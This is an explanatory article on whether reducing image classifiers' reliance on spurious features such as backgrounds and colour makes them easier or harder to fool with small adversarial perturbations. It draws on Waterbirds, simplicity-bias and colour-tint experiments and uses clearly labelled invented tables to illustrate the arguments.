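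Both methods need some images that break the usual correlation, and background swapping creates them. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026), a person marks which patches show the bird in 287 Waterbirds images. A second network learns from these labels to separate birds from backgrounds in the other images. An image generator fills the hole that each bird leaves, and the classifier trains on birds pasted onto backgrounds from either class. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

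| Training | All four groups in the training set | Only birds on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group-based | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy, without group information, to decide when to stop training, which may have put the group-based method at a disadvantage. Even so, these methods can clearly reduce reliance on the background when the training data suit them. Worst-group accuracy does not measure how easily an attacker can fool the networks.

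### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train networks on Waterbirds with each method, starting from the same weights, and attack the whole image at a range of budgets beginning well below one grey level. Robust accuracy should be reported separately for birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, because an average can hide opposite effects. In the invented example below, the top row shows the robust accuracies of a network that uses the background, and the bottom row shows those of a network that ignores it.

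| Invented network | Matching background | Mismatched background | Test set with 95% matching | Test set with 50% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 40% | 5% | 38% | 23% |
| Ignores the background | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Ignoring the background makes this classifier easier to attack on ordinary test images but harder to attack on test images without the correlation. A study that used only one of these test sets would find only one of the effects.

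The training methods also change more than how much the network relies on the background. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Sagawa and colleagues combined the worst-group loss with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images. Regularisation might itself affect resistance to attacks. Roder and Schweighofer resize, move and rotate the birds before pasting them. For a fair comparison, the standard network would need the same regularisation and the same alterations to the birds.

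Last-layer retraining avoids most of these problems because it keeps the internal features fixed, so any change in robust accuracy must come from how the final layer weights them. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* found that the method does not remove all spurious correlations, so an experimenter would also have to measure how much the classifier still relies on them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses last-layer retraining to test whether group-based methods improve a network's features or only their weighting. The same method could help show whether a change in resistance to attacks comes from the features or from how the last layer weights them.

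Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is another way to run the test without masks or group labels. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that larger rates reduced reliance on spurious features across many datasets and network designs. They attribute this partly to confident errors on images that break the correlation. A network's loss is 4.6 when it gives the true class a probability of 0.01, compared with 1.2 for a probability of 0.3, so a few such images can strongly influence training. "Robustness" in the paper means robustness to spurious correlations, so the results do not settle whether larger learning rates also help against attacks.

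### Simple features and small margins

The main argument for a link is based on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to favour whatever feature is easiest to learn. If all the swans in a training set are white and all the bears are brown or black, a network can separate them by colour and never learn their shapes. It will then mislabel black swans and polar bears.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label but need decision boundaries of different complexity. Their networks used only the simplest feature, even when the others were equally predictive. This simplicity bias left a very small margin, which is the distance from an image to the decision boundary, so small perturbations could change the prediction. On these datasets, neither adversarial training nor combining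 several networks removed this bias.

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues, 2022) examines a small network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 5s on coloured backgrounds. The 1s were mostly on reddish backgrounds and the 5s on greenish ones, but some shades occurred with both, so shape predicted the label better than colour. Even so, 26 of the 32 features in the last internal layer tracked colour and only 4 tracked shape. When the colours were random, accuracy fell from 99.9 to 59.1 per cent.

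Copying a feature increases its influence because the final layer tends towards the largest margin measured in the network's own features. Addepalli and colleagues illustrate this with two equally predictive inputs, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus noise between −0.5 and 0.5. If the internal layers copy one input d times, the final layer gives every copy the same weight as the other input, so the copied input receives d/(d + 1) of the total weight.

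The same example can show how this affects an attacker, who has to change the inputs rather than the internal features. In this version, the copied input is colour and the other input is shape. The table gives the smallest perturbation that can bring any image to the decision boundary.

| Classifier | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both equally | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
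| Five copies of colour | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Uses shape alone | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reducing the excess weight on colour makes the classifier harder to attack in the ℓ2 norm, but removing colour completely makes it easier to attack than before, because the attacker can then concentrate on shape. Small margins are therefore a reason not to rely on too few features, whether or not those features are spurious. Addepalli and colleagues' remedy is consistent with this, since it requires another function to reconstruct the internal features from the network's output, so the output must carry information about shape as well as colour. With this remedy, accuracy with random colours rose to 64.9 per cent.

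### When colour is the fragile feature

Colour and shape are equally hard to change in that example, but they need not be. *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts*, a set of slides by Netrapalli on the same research, compares a model trained on data in which colour predicts the label perfectly with one trained on data in which shape does. Both were 99 per cent accurate on unaltered images. Under perturbations of size 0.1, the colour model's accuracy fell to 53 per cent and the shape model's to 85 per cent.

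This is the most direct evidence that a network using a spurious feature can be easier to attack than one using a core feature, but it is limited. The figures do not appear in the preprints of the two papers that the slides summarise, and the slides give few details of the attack. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison does not show what would happen if one network stopped using colour.

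Colour can be a fragile feature because a small change in pixel values can change the class it indicates. In a related experiment, Nasery, Addepalli and colleagues (2022), in *DAFT*, placed pictures of tops and shoes on backgrounds ranging from pure red to pure green. Tops had the redder half of the range and shoes the greener half, with a small overlap. A background with a red level of 140 and a green level of 115 therefore indicates a top, and one with the values swapped indicates a shoe. An attacker can cross the dividing line from either background by changing each of the two channels by about 13 grey levels.

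The attacks did mainly change the colour of the images. On average, the most affected colour feature in the network changed by 11 times its original value, and the most affected shape feature by only 0.4 times. One would expect adversarial training to discourage such a network from using colour, but training the whole network adversarially did not help:

| Training | Shape features, of 32 | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, random colours |
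|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | 99.9% | 60% |
| Adversarial, whole network | 8 | 98.3% | 58% |
| Standard, then adversarial for the last layer only | 2 | 99.5% | 64% |

Nasery and colleagues suggest that adversarial training produced more shape features, but that these were worse because they followed the true shape less closely. Training only the last layer adversarially kept the better features and gave them more weight. The same method raised a large ResNet's average accuracy on three collections of shifted images from 78.4 to 79.9 per cent, while adversarially training the whole network gave 78.5 per cent.

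These gains are small, and they concern how attacks affect spurious reliance, not whether reducing that reliance makes a classifier harder to attack. But they suggest that the two problems overlap when small perturbations can change the spurious feature. Researchers are still pursuing this approach. For example, *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) uses adversarial retraining to try to remove shortcuts from traffic-sign classifiers.

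### A colour shift that improves robust accuracy

Moayeri and colleagues made colour a spurious feature in a different way and got the opposite result. They tinted CIFAR-10 images by adding 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, to the red or green channel of every pixel. The usual tint was red for the first five classes, which include cats, and green for the other five, which include dogs. The ratio of usual to reversed tints ranged from 1:1, where the tint is unrelated to the label, to 19:1. They then trained ResNet-18s without adversarial examples and tested each on images with the same ratio as its training data.

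Clean accuracy rose with the ratio, as expected when an extra clue is available, but accuracy under attack rose more. The accuracy gap between the networks with the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered images. Moayeri and colleagues found a similar effect when they made images brighter or darker instead of tinting them.

The tint can help because it adds evidence that the attacker has to overcome. Suppose the animal's appearance favours "cat" over "dog" by 3 to 1. A red tint that favours "cat" by 19 to 1 raises the odds to 57 to 1. An attacker who cannot alter the tint has to make the animal's appearance favour "dog" by more than 19 to 1, whereas without the tint anything above 1 to 1 would be enough.

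Altering the tint takes a large perturbation. Turning a red tint into a green one means changing two channels by 0.25 in all 1,024 pixels, which has an ℓ2 length of

0.25 × √2,048 = 11.3

An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, common for CIFAR-10, covers about 4 per cent of that change, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers an eighth. Nasery and colleagues' backgrounds are easier to attack because their colours form a continuous range, with some images close to the dividing line, while the injected tints have a wide gap between them.

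A large cue can still be vulnerable, since a network might detect the tint through an internal feature that an attacker can disturb in some other way. The rise in robust accuracy suggests that any such weakness did not cancel the benefit here.

To test whether natural backgrounds have the same effect, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet-9 images with either same-class or random backgrounds, then tested each network on the same kind of image. Most of the networks had already been adversarially trained, and the attacks used the same norm and budget as that training, which avoids the floor effect. Every network was more accurate on same-class backgrounds, with or without attacks, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack.

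These experiments refute the claim that spurious features always make a classifier easier to attack. They do not show what happens when a given network stops using such a feature, because the networks being compared were also tested on different images, and an informative tint or background makes the task itself easier. The advantage also lasts only while the correlation holds. A cat with a green tint starts with odds of 3 to 19 against the right answer, so the network gets it wrong without any attack.

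### Which spurious features it helps to remove

Whether removing a spurious feature helps depends on how much evidence the feature provides and how much of that evidence an attacker can take away. The table gives invented amounts of evidence for "ship" in a photograph of a ship at sea, assuming the attacker can reduce all three at once.

| Feature | Evidence before attack | Most the attacker can remove | Evidence after attack |
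|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the hull | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Open sea | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Faint grain in the water | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

The attack fails because the total is still positive. Without the grain, the total after the attack would rise to 2.3, but without the sea it would fall to −0.5 and the attack would succeed. Both features are spurious, but only the grain is non-robust.

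If the ship is on land and the classifier treats land as evidence against ships, removing that dependence helps with or without an attack. The expected effects of removing a spurious feature are therefore:

| Spurious feature | Images in which the correlation holds | Images that break it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reverse it, such as faint grain or a colour close to the dividing line | Harder to attack | Harder to attack |
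| It survives the attack, such as open sea or a strong tint | Easier to attack | Harder to attack |

The table assumes that the network's use of its other features stays the same. But a network that can no longer use the sea may rely more on the hull's outline or fine texture. The texture is easy to reverse, so a network that switched to it could become easier to attack while depending less on backgrounds.
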